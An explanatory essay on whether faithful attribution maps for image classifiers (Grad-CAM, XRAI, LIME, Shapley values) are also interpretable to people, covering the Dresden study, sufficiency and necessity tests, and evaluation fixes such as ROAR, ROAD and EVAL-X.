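# Do explanations that are faithful to a neural network also make sense to people?

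## What do fidelity and interpretability mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence tries to show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that label photographs. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a lighthouse. An explanation method can estimate which 5% of the picture mattered most to the label and black out the rest. What remains may be the lantern room and a strip of the tower, or it may be the foot of the tower with some rocks. This cut-out has fidelity if it shows what drove the network's output, and interpretability if a person can tell what it is. It is not obvious that cut-outs with more fidelity are also easier for people to interpret. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) tested this at TU Dresden by having people and a network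 classify the same cut-outs.

### From a photograph to a segment

A classifier computes a good deal more than one label. The network in the Dresden study was a ResNet-152, a common design with 152 layers, and it had learned 365 kinds of scene from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs. For each photograph it computes a raw score $y^c$ for every class $c$, and the softmax function turns the 365 scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

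$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_k e^{y^k}}$$

The classifier's label is the class with the highest $p_c$. Our lighthouse might score 0.90 for "lighthouse", 0.04 for "windmill" and very small values for the other 363 classes. People often read these scores as probabilities, but a classifier that outputs 0.90 isn't guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

An attribution method scores each part of the picture by how important it is to one of these outputs. The scores, laid out over the picture, form an attribution map, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. Each map is for one class, so the same photograph has one map for "lighthouse" and another for "windmill".

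A segment shows the 5% of pixels with the highest scores on the map and leaves the rest black. Müller and colleagues showed their pictures at 1024 by 1024 pixels, so each segment had about 52,000 pixels, the area of a square with sides of 229 pixels. These pixels may form several separate regions.

Turning a heat map into a segment loses information, because the map grades each pixel's importance and the segment only includes or excludes it. A segment made from the top 5% of pixels is a fair summary of the map if they carry nearly all the importance. But if the next 5% score almost as high, the cutoff is arbitrary, and nobody can tell this from the segment. Blacking out the other 95% of the photograph also creates an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model learned from. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, warn that the sharp boundary between mask and picture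 can affect the output in unintended ways, and in their own tests they blur the rest of the picture instead. A faithful map can therefore yield a segment on which the network performs badly.

### How Grad-CAM and XRAI reach their maps

Müller and colleagues took their segments from two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which work quite differently. Both highlight connected areas rather than scattered pixels, which is supposed to make their explanations easier for people to understand.

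Grad-CAM starts deep inside the network. A convolutional network passes the picture through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in late layers respond to things like parts of objects. The layers after the last convolutional one no longer keep track of where anything is, so Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at that layer and work out how much each of its feature maps $A^k$ matters to the class. They take the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of the feature map, and average over all $Z$ cells:

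$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ tells roughly how much the lighthouse score would rise if feature map $k$ were a little stronger everywhere. The method then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, since those cells probably belong to some other class. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, and interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph. A segment covering five per cent of the map is therefore based on about ten of the 196 cells, and its smooth outline comes from the interpolation.

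XRAI begins at the other end, with the pixels. Its raw material is an older method, Integrated Gradients, which fades the photograph in from a blank baseline picture and adds up the gradients along the way. (The gradient at the finished photograph alone can be close to zero when the network's output has already levelled off.) With $x$ for the photograph, $x'$ for the baseline and $F$ for the network's output for the class, pixel $i$ receives

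$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

These scores have a useful property called completeness, which means they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ over the whole picture. If the lighthouse output is 0.90 for the photograph and 0.01 for the blank image, the pixels' scores add up to 0.89.

The factor in front of the integral is the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however much it matters. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a black beetle whose body gets no credit while the bright background does. XRAI therefore uses both a black and a white baseline. A pixel's distances from the two always add up to 1, so dark and bright pixels get the same total weight.

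Attributions for single pixels are still unreliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues built toy functions of two pixels in which a small change to either pixel sharply lowers the output. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels an attribution of zero, but the sum of the two was always correct, which is the reason for working with regions. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, if adding the dog lowers the output for "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, the attributions in the dog's region sum to −0.4, whatever the values for individual pixels.

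To get regions, XRAI cuts the picture up along its visible edges, six times over at different degrees of fineness, so that no single way of cutting decides the result. It then starts from an empty mask $M$ and keeps adding the region $s$ with the highest score per unit of new area:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s\setminus M)}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the pixel's score from Integrated Gradients and $s\setminus M$ is the part of the region that the mask does not yet cover. Regions are ranked by importance in the order they enter the mask. Müller and colleagues smoothed the finished map slightly before cutting out the top 5%, to make the result comparable with their other segments.

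Grad-CAM and XRAI can produce different maps for the same decision by the same network because they measure importance differently. Grad-CAM measures it on a coarse grid near the network's output, using the gradient at the photograph. XRAI measures it at the input, along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and then fits the scores to regions outlined from the picture alone. The region step also works with other scores, and *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) replaced Integrated Gradients with several alternatives. Grad-CAM tends to highlight one spot and expand from there, while XRAI can highlight separate areas. For a picture of a spaniel, Grad-CAM started at one eye and spread outwards, while XRAI highlighted both eyes and the snout. Müller and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM often highlighted the lower part of the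 tower in pictures of lighthouses.

Two explanation methods can highlight differently shaped areas of an image and still be about equally faithful to the network. Kapishnikov and colleagues sharpened blurred photographs step by step, starting with the parts each method ranked as most important, and recorded how soon a ResNet50 classified them correctly. On a scale where higher is better, XRAI scored 0.728 and Grad-CAM scored 0.727.

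### Three words that are easy to confuse

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Many authors call it "faithfulness" or "correctness", and the adjective is "faithful". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it. If the reason is plausible but doesn't reflect what drove the prediction, the judge will rely on it, which may be worse than having no reason at all. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states explicitly that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

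Nobody can check an explanation directly against the true reasons for an output. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Two proxies matter for segments. Sufficiency is how well the kept part alone reproduces the original output. Necessity (called "comprehensiveness" in work on text) is how much the output falls when one removes that part. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. In a photograph of two lighthouses, for example, either tower alone may be enough for the label, so neither is necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that fidelity is a matter of degree. An explanation shorter than the model must leave something out, so a perfectly faithful one is, in their word, a "unicorn", and it makes more sense to ask whether an explanation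 is faithful enough for its use.

Interpretability here means how well people can use an explanation for a stated task. Researchers can measure it by accuracy, speed or ratings. The task has to be stated because the same segment may be good for recognising a lighthouse but useless for predicting the network's output for the next photograph. Interpretability also depends on the audience, since a specialist may be able to use a small network of probabilities where a layperson wants a short list of weighted features. It differs from plausibility because a person can find a segment convincing and still fail at the task.

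Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and real experts. The example in *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) is a test in which doctors make diagnoses with the system's help.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists the usual forms, among them a forced choice between two options and forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from an explanation.
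- Functionally-grounded evaluation does without people and computes a formal score as a stand-in.

Asking a person to recognise a segment is a human-grounded test, then, and feeding the segment back to the network is a functionally-grounded one.

An explanation can be faithful, interpretable, both or neither. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give an example of both in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with explanations that highlighted patches of the picture. Before seeing the explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned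 snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The explanations were faithful to what the classifier did, and people could understand them well enough to use them.

A complete print-out of a network's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. Simpler models can have the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will understand it, even if they can inspect every weight.

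Jacovi and Goldberg invent a text explainer to illustrate the reverse case. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the outputs with highlighted content words and make better decisions. The explanation is therefore interpretable, by the definition above, for the task of deciding when to rely on the model, but its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

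It is easy to produce an explanation that is neither faithful nor interpretable. A patch cut at random from the lighthouse photograph may well be a piece of sky that had no bearing on the label and in which no one could recognise a lighthouse. The background of the black beetle is perhaps a real example.

### Three strengths of the correspondence claim

We can't tell from these cases alone how common they are. Explanations with higher fidelity might still usually be more interpretable to people. This is the correspondence claim, and it can mean at least three things.

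The claim that more faithful explanations are also more interpretable can be about single explanations: of any two segments, the more faithful one is also easier to recognise. It can also be about conditions such as image types. If segments of objects are on average more faithful than segments of landscapes, people also do better with objects. Or it can be about rankings of methods, where the method with the higher average fidelity also has the higher average interpretability. None of these guarantees the others. In an example with invented numbers, methods A and B each explain one picture of an object and one of a landscape.

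| Picture | Method | Fidelity | People who recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A | 0.8 | 80% |
| Object | B | 0.7 | 90% |
| Landscape | A | 0.4 | 40% |
| Landscape | B | 0.3 | 50% |

Objects score higher than landscapes on both fidelity (0.75 against 0.35) and recognition (85% against 45%), so the claim that more faithful explanations are easier to recognise holds for image types. It fails for methods, because A has higher fidelity than B (0.6 against 0.5) but lower recognition (60% against 70%). It also fails for single explanations, because A's segment of the object is more faithful than B's but fewer people recognise it. If the labels were swapped, so that the methods were called "object" and "landscape" and the image types A and B, the claim would hold for methods but fail for image types and single explanations.

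The claim can hold for every explanation and still give the wrong ranking of methods. Suppose method A produces two segments, each with a fidelity of 0.5 and each recognised by 55% of people. Method B produces one with a fidelity of 0.1, which 50% recognise, and one with a fidelity of 0.8, which 95% recognise. Across these segments, higher fidelity always goes with higher recognition. But A has the higher average fidelity (0.5 against 0.45), while B has the higher average recognition (72.5% against 55%), because recognition rises slowly at first and then steeply. The same could happen when comparing two image types.

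Which version matters depends on who is asking. A developer who picks the method with the best fidelity score to help users needs the claim about rankings to be true. A radiologist looking at one heat map needs the claim about single explanations to be true, not one about averages. Evidence for one version should not be treated as evidence for another.

### Four positions

The most common view is that fidelity and interpretability go together, though people usually assume this rather than argue for it at length. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find this assumption behind the habit of developing and ranking methods by computed fidelity scores, which are much cheaper than user studies. The reasoning is that an explanation that misrepresents the model will mislead whoever relies on it, so a more faithful one should give people a better understanding.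 *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) provides some supporting evidence, reporting a positive correlation between fidelity and plausibility for explanations that language models write. However, the sample was small, and GPT-4o, itself a language model, judged plausibility.

Others hold that the two trade off. Selvaraju and colleagues put it flatly: the more faithful a visualisation, the less interpretable it typically is, since the fully faithful one would be a description of the entire model. LIME, the method behind the wolf explanations, has the trade-off built into its mathematics. To explain one output of a complicated model $f$, it fits a simple model $g$ that imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of the input $x$. For a photograph, it divides the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits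 a sum with one weight per patch. The explanation is the $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term is the loss of fidelity. It adds up the squared differences between $f$ and $g$ over all the altered copies $z$, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original ($z'$ is the list of patches left visible in $z$):

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

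The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ patches, and they set $K$ to 10 in one example. Raising $K$ to 20 cannot increase the smallest achievable loss, because every ten-patch explanation is still available. It can improve fidelity, but the user may have more patches to take in.

$\Omega$ measures complexity, so using it to measure interpretability relies on the reasonable assumption that simpler explanations are easier for people to understand. The trade-off also applies only to the best explanations available, and a poor one can become both more faithful and more interpretable. Selvaraju and colleagues report such a case in the same paper that states the trade-off. When they combined Grad-CAM with an older pixel-level method, Guided Backpropagation, people could tell which of two objects a picture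 explained in 61.23% of cases, compared with 44.44% for the older method alone. The combined method also agreed better with a test that covers patches of the image and measures how the score changes, with the rank correlation rising from 0.168 to 0.261.

A third camp treats fidelity and interpretability as independent. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to evaluate fidelity without human judgement of the explanation, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This makes fidelity and interpretability separate concepts, though they could still correlate. But Baer and colleagues review several comparisons of explanation methods on images that found no clear link between fidelity scores and what people could do. On this view, interpretability has to be designed for separately. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered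 Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they spot fake product reviews and had a language model write explanations around those cues. In a test with 166 participants, the written explanations had advantages over highlighted words on measures including understandability and satisfaction. However, this procedure doesn't guarantee that the classifier used the same cues.

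Müller and colleagues take the remaining position, that the relation depends on the method, the image and who does the interpreting. In a plot of interpretability against fidelity, such a relation could look like the same shapeless cloud as independence. Colouring the points by image type or method can help distinguish the two. If fidelity and interpretability are independent, the points of each colour also form a shapeless cloud. If their relation depends on the conditions, interpretability may rise with fidelity for lighthouses but not for dining rooms, so an average over both would describe neither.

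## Should a network classify its own explanations best?

Müller and colleagues used 240 segments. Half came from Grad-CAM and XRAI and explained the network's own decisions. The other half showed what people had picked out in the same photographs, either through their eye movements or by outlining the most relevant area. One can argue for either half as the one the network should classify best.

### Two hypotheses in conflict

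According to the shared-information hypothesis, people and the network do well and badly on the same segments because both need the same visual information. For example, any classifier, human or artificial, can tell a lighthouse from a windmill by the lantern room, and people are good at finding such parts. Segments chosen by people should therefore work best for both people and the network. The hypothesis also applies to the two attribution methods, so if people do badly with Grad-CAM on some type of image, the network should too.

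The self-classification hypothesis is that, if Grad-CAM and XRAI are faithful, the network should classify their segments better than segments chosen by people. Both methods computed their segments from the inner workings of this particular ResNet, which the people knew nothing about. If the methods are faithful, those segments contain what drove the network's decisions.

Müller and colleagues accepted part of each view. They thought it unrealistic to expect the network to classify people's segments best. They expected it to do better on the other segments, because those were explanations of the same network.

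The hypotheses conflict only because the two groups of segments differ. All the segments would show the same area if people and the network relied on the same parts of a photograph, and if attribution maps and human choices both captured those parts. But Müller and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and report that these usually found low to medium similarity between human attention and attribution maps. They give three possible reasons. First, the network may rely on parts that are poor evidence for the class. Faithful maps will then look odd to people, and the self-classification hypothesis should hold. Second, the maps may misrepresent a network that relies on the same parts as people, in which case the network should classify people's segments best. Third, people may be mistaken about which parts matter, so their segments could be poor for both people and the network.

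One experiment can hardly settle both hypotheses, because they require different networks. Testing self-classification requires the network that the maps explain, while testing whether people and networks in general need the same information requires a network that had no part in making the segments. Otherwise the attribution methods have an unfair advantage. Müller and colleagues used the same ResNet to make the segments and to classify them, and they accept that their data cannot show whether people and networks benefit from the same areas in general.

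### The argument for self-classification

Written out, the argument needs more than the fidelity of the map:

1. The attribution map is faithful: it ranks the parts of the photograph by how much they drove the network's output.
2. The parts that drove the output most are also the parts that best reproduce it on their own.
3. The network responds to these parts in the segment as it did in the photograph, although everything else is now black.
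4. The response depends on what is visible in the segment and not on the shape of the cut-out.
5. People's segments contain less of what drove the output.
6. The score measures how well the network reproduces its original decision.

Therefore the network scores higher on segments that explain its own decisions than on segments chosen by people.

If the network scores higher on people's segments, at least one of the six premises is false. We can conclude that it is the first only if the other five are secure. A higher score on the network's own explanations proves little about fidelity, because a false premise can raise that score too.

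Premise 5 is weaker than it looks. People could choose well without knowing anything about the network if it had learned the cues they use themselves. Each human segment in the Dresden study also combined the choices of up to 25 people, which evens out individual oddities, while an attribution map has to be accurate for each photograph without this averaging.

### Scoring the decision that the network made

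Let $\hat c$ be the class that the network predicts for the full photograph $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same photograph after some baseline, such as black, has replaced everything outside the segment $S$. The usual measure of sufficiency is the drop in the score of the predicted class:

$$\text{sufficiency drop} = p_{\hat c}(x) - p_{\hat c}(x_S)$$

A small drop means high sufficiency. If our lighthouse scores 0.90 in the full photograph and 0.70 in the segment, the drop is 0.20. For necessity, one blacks out the segment and keeps the rest, $x_{\setminus S}$:

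$$\text{necessity drop} = p_{\hat c}(x) - p_{\hat c}(x_{\setminus S})$$

Here a large drop means that the segment was necessary.

Both formulas use the predicted class, even when it is wrong, because fidelity concerns the decision the network made. For example, a network might label a photograph of a windmill "lighthouse", with a score of 0.60 against 0.30 for "windmill". A faithful segment might show the white tower without the sails and score 0.55 for "lighthouse" and 0.10 for "windmill", reproducing the error with almost the same score. A person would probably choose the sails, and that segment might score 0.05 for "lighthouse" and 0.70 for "windmill". The score for the predicted class therefore drops by 0.05 with the faithful segment and by 0.55 with the person's. If the formulas used the true class instead, the person's segment would rate higher, at 0.70 against 0.10, even though it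 does not explain why the network labeled the photograph "lighthouse".

Müller and colleagues recorded the network's score for the correct label, which they call true class certainty, and whether that label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Scoring the true class instead of the predicted class makes no difference for photographs that the network had classified correctly, but it puts faithful segments at a disadvantage for the others. The test was therefore somewhat biased against the self-classification hypothesis. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) lists the choice between predicted and true class among the design decisions that affect tests of this type.

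True class certainty also doesn't compare the segment's score with the full photograph's. Suppose the network gives a lighthouse a score of only 0.30 because houses surround it. Showing the network only the lighthouse may raise the score to 0.80. The segment is then easier to classify than the photograph, with a sufficiency drop of −0.50, but it doesn't reproduce the original decision, which the houses influenced. Choosing segments by their highest score therefore favours those that improve the network's classification over those that explain it.

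### Two accurate accounts of one decision

The premise that the most important parts are also the most sufficient ones can fail even if nothing goes wrong with the map or the mask. Divide a photograph of a lighthouse into three regions of equal size. A and B are the two halves of the tower, and C is the lantern room. Suppose the network's score for "lighthouse" depends as follows on what is visible:

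| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 |
| A | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 |
| None | 0 |

The whole tower alone gives a score of 0.9. Half a tower adds almost nothing, and the lantern room gives 0.6 with or without half a tower.

One way to find the most important region is to remove each in turn from the full photograph. Removing A or B lowers the network's score by 0.3, while removing C doesn't lower it because the tower is still there. By this test, the explanation should show A or B. But C scores highest when shown alone, at 0.6, while A alone scores 0.1.

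Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take all combinations into account. They add the regions to an empty picture one by one, in every possible order, and credit each region with the average amount by which it raises the score. If $v(T)$ is the score with the set of regions $T$ visible and $n$ is the number of regions, region $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \text{ without } i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

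The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in $T$ come before $i$. With three regions there are six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.367 |

The averages add up to 0.9, the score of the full photograph, and C has the highest. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) argue for additive importance values of this kind because only one set of them satisfies certain desirable properties. But the removal test and Shapley values both describe the same eight scores correctly. Removal shows how the score changes close to the full photograph, while Shapley values average the changes along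 the way from an empty picture to the full one.

Grad-CAM and XRAI differ in a similar way. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ run from 0 (region blanked out) to 1 (fully visible). The simplest function that fits all eight scores is

$$F = 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.6c + 0.7ab - 0.1ac - 0.1bc - 0.4abc$$

The gradient of $F$ at the full photograph, where all three regions equal 1, is 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, the same as in the removal test. Integrated Gradients, which XRAI builds on, fades all three regions in together and gives 0.267, 0.267 and 0.367, the Shapley values. Grad-CAM takes its gradient at the full photograph (though at a late layer rather than at the pixels), so on such a photograph it could well highlight half of the tower while XRAI highlights the lantern room. A real network is much less tidy than $F$, but faithful methods can disagree just because they take gradients at different points.

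If a person chooses the lantern room as the one region to show the network, it gets a score of 0.6, while the explanation by removal gets 0.1. The person's choice scores higher even though the explanation by removal is an accurate account of the network's own decision. In Dresden, the network did best on the outlines that people drew, which could have happened even with accurate maps.

The size of the segment also matters. If it can contain two regions, the removal test picks A and B, which together score 0.9, while the Shapley values pick C and one half of the tower, which together score 0.6. The removal test scored lower with one region but scores higher with two, so a ranking of methods at 5% of the picture may not hold at 10%.

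Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) prove in *DeepFaith* that a single map can be optimal on ten measures of fidelity at once, including tests that delete and insert parts of the input. Their proof assumes that the map's values order all sets of parts correctly, so that removing a set with a higher total value never lowers the network's score by less. No such map exists for the lighthouse. Removing B lowers the score more than removing C does, so B must have a higher value than C, and A and B together must have a higher value than A and C together. But removing A and B lowers the score by only 0.3, while removing A and C lowers it by 0.8. The theorem applies where the importance of parts adds up, but photographs in which one part can stand in for another violate its assumption.

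An explanation method could search directly for the segment of a given small size with the smallest sufficiency drop. The self-classification hypothesis would be true almost by definition for that method, since nobody could choose a better segment of the same size. Grad-CAM and XRAI don't search this way.

### Photographs that are mostly black

All of this assumed that a network shown part of a photograph gives a meaningful score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason to doubt this. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the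 photographs had survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels, but the network trained on normal photographs couldn't use it.

The same goes for the Dresden network and its mostly black segments. A low self-classification score could therefore mean that the segment left out what drove the decision, or only that the black area disturbed the network. A high score is better evidence, because the network reached it despite the disturbance, but a mostly black picture might also raise the score of a class whose photographs are often dark. The disturbance may also distort comparisons between segments, because a segment made of many small spots has more artificial edges than one compact area, and those edges may cause part of the disturbance.

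Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. If the method found the right pixels, the new networks should do badly. Many popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking. ROAR measures necessity, but training a network on segments could measure sufficiency in the same way.

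Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each condition. A worse problem for the self-classification hypothesis is that the retrained network is not the one that made the decisions. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model. If a new network learns to classify the segments, they must contain the necessary information, but the old network may have relied on something else.

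An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use in support of ROAR brings this out. They generated data with 16 features by the rule

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

The label is the sign of $z$, and only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. The next test used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve other features at the top. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly as those twelve were removed, which made the worthless ranking look good. When the model was retrained, its accuracy held until the informative features started being removed.

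Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But the noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features through $\mathbf{d}$, and a linear model fitted to such data will generally give weight to the other 12 features to subtract that noise from the four informative ones. The original model did use those 12. The ranking was therefore somewhat better as a description of that model than as a description of the data, for which it was as bad as it could be.

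Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy causes another difficulty. If the same information occurs in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. They therefore repeat the test at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop.

One can also change what replaces the removed pixels instead of changing the network. Poolpol and colleagues tried this on breast MRI scans. They removed parts of each scan from the most to the least important and averaged the network's score along the way, so a lower average indicates a better explanation. When they filled the gaps with an extreme black, far outside the scans' normal range, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order 0.355. The fill was so disruptive that it hardly mattered which parts were missing. When they used each scan's own darkest value, which is closer to the Dresden mask, Grad-CAM scored 0.323 and the random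 order 0.476.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer to use attention masking in a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. Masking switches off the influence of the missing patches, so nothing has to fill the gaps. With masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, against 0.512 for the random order. The network needs no retraining, which is what a test of self-classification requires. But the technique doesn't work on a convolutional network like the Dresden ResNet, and a scan with most of its patches missing may still be unlike anything in the training data. They also tested only one task, with a classifier that was right 57% of the time.

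As a simpler change, Müller and colleagues suggest darkening the photograph gradually according to importance instead of cutting along a sharp edge. They think this might fundamentally change their results. Gradual darkening would remove the artificial edges and show which areas mattered most, but the network would also receive faint information from outside the top 5%, and segments would no longer all reveal the same amount.

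### When the shape of the mask gives away the label

Retraining introduces its own fault. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), an early source on this, noted that a retrained network gains additional cues from the positions of the missing pixels.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector network receives the whole picture and selects which pixels to keep, and a predictor network classifies the picture from those pixels. On pictures of handwritten digits, the predictor was right 96% of the time when the selector could keep only one pixel.

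No one can tell a 3 from an 8 by a single pixel. The selector had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it kept, using one position for a 3 and another for an 8. Ten positions are enough for ten classes. The pixel therefore scores very well on sufficiency even though it is useless as an explanation.

Such a code can also hide an input that did affect the output. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain whose level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which other test is informative. If the level is abnormal, cardiac imaging predicts mortality. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may predict it better. A selector can keep the right image for each patient and leave out troponin, because the choice of image already reveals whether the level was abnormal. The prediction is as good as before, but the explanation omits a measurement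 that every prediction depended on.

Ordinary attribution methods leak too, although nobody trains them to. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, black-and-white shapes without a single pixel of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks of one method, compared with 85% for full pictures. They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $x'$ be the picture after masking, $M$ the mask and $Y$ the class, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

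$$I(x';Y) = I(x';Y\mid M) + I(Y;M) - I(Y;M\mid x')$$

A test of an explanation should measure only the first term on the right, which is what the visible pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself, and the last is what the mask would still reveal to someone who has the masked picture. With a uniform fill, anyone can work out the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and the information in the mask counts in full.

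In a test that keeps the segment, leakage inflates the score, so a high self-classification score may reflect the outline of the cut-out more than its content. Leakage is less likely to explain a low score, unless the outline happens to suggest another class. In a removal test with retraining, leakage lowers the score of a good method. Rong and colleagues imagine a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good method removes the object, but the retrained network can use the position of the hole instead, so accuracy stays high and the method scores poorly.

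The Dresden network never trained on masks, so it could not have learned a code. But a cut-out shaped like a tower still looks like a tower, and both people and networks may respond to that. This would favour the outlines that people drew around objects and XRAI, which follows the visible edges in a picture, over the smooth areas of Grad-CAM and the rounded spots that come from eye movements. One could test this by laying the mask from a lighthouse over a photograph of a wheat field. If the network's score for "lighthouse" rises, the shape is responsible.

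Rong and colleagues developed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills in missing pixels in a way that hides which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, solves the resulting equations for the entire gap, and adds a little noise. With this fill, the rankings with and without retraining agreed closely. Their rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a uniform fill. ROAD therefore leaves out retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

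This is a considerable improvement for self-classification, because the network being tested is again the one that made the decisions. ROAD also helps to explain why sufficiency and necessity disagree so often. Removing the least important pixels first tests sufficiency, since the important part remains until the end, and removing the most important first tests necessity. The two tests' rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01 with a uniform fill and retraining, and 0.61 with ROAD's fill, so much of the disagreement came from the fill. Some of the rest may be genuine, as in the lighthouse with three regions, and Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement would be desirable.

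Filling in missing pixels by averaging over their neighbours works well when the pixels are scattered, but poorly when the gap is large. If 95% of a photograph is missing in one piece, the equations spread the colours at the edge of the remaining segment over the rest of the picture. The result is a smear that is also unlike the images the network was trained on.

Jethani and colleagues propose another remedy, EVAL-X, in which a separate network classifies the segments. It is trained on pictures in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being removed, independently of the others. Because the removal doesn't depend on a picture's content, the network can't learn a code from it. But this network is different from the one that made the decisions, and random removal almost never leaves a compact 5% of a photograph, so real segments remain unfamiliar to it. EVAL-X also misses some codes. *Goodhart's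 Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes highlights for film reviews that encode the predicted label and use nothing else from the model. EVAL-X flags an explanation as a code if its accuracy falls below a cutoff, but with ten highlighted words its accuracy was as high as 83.7%, which is above that cutoff.

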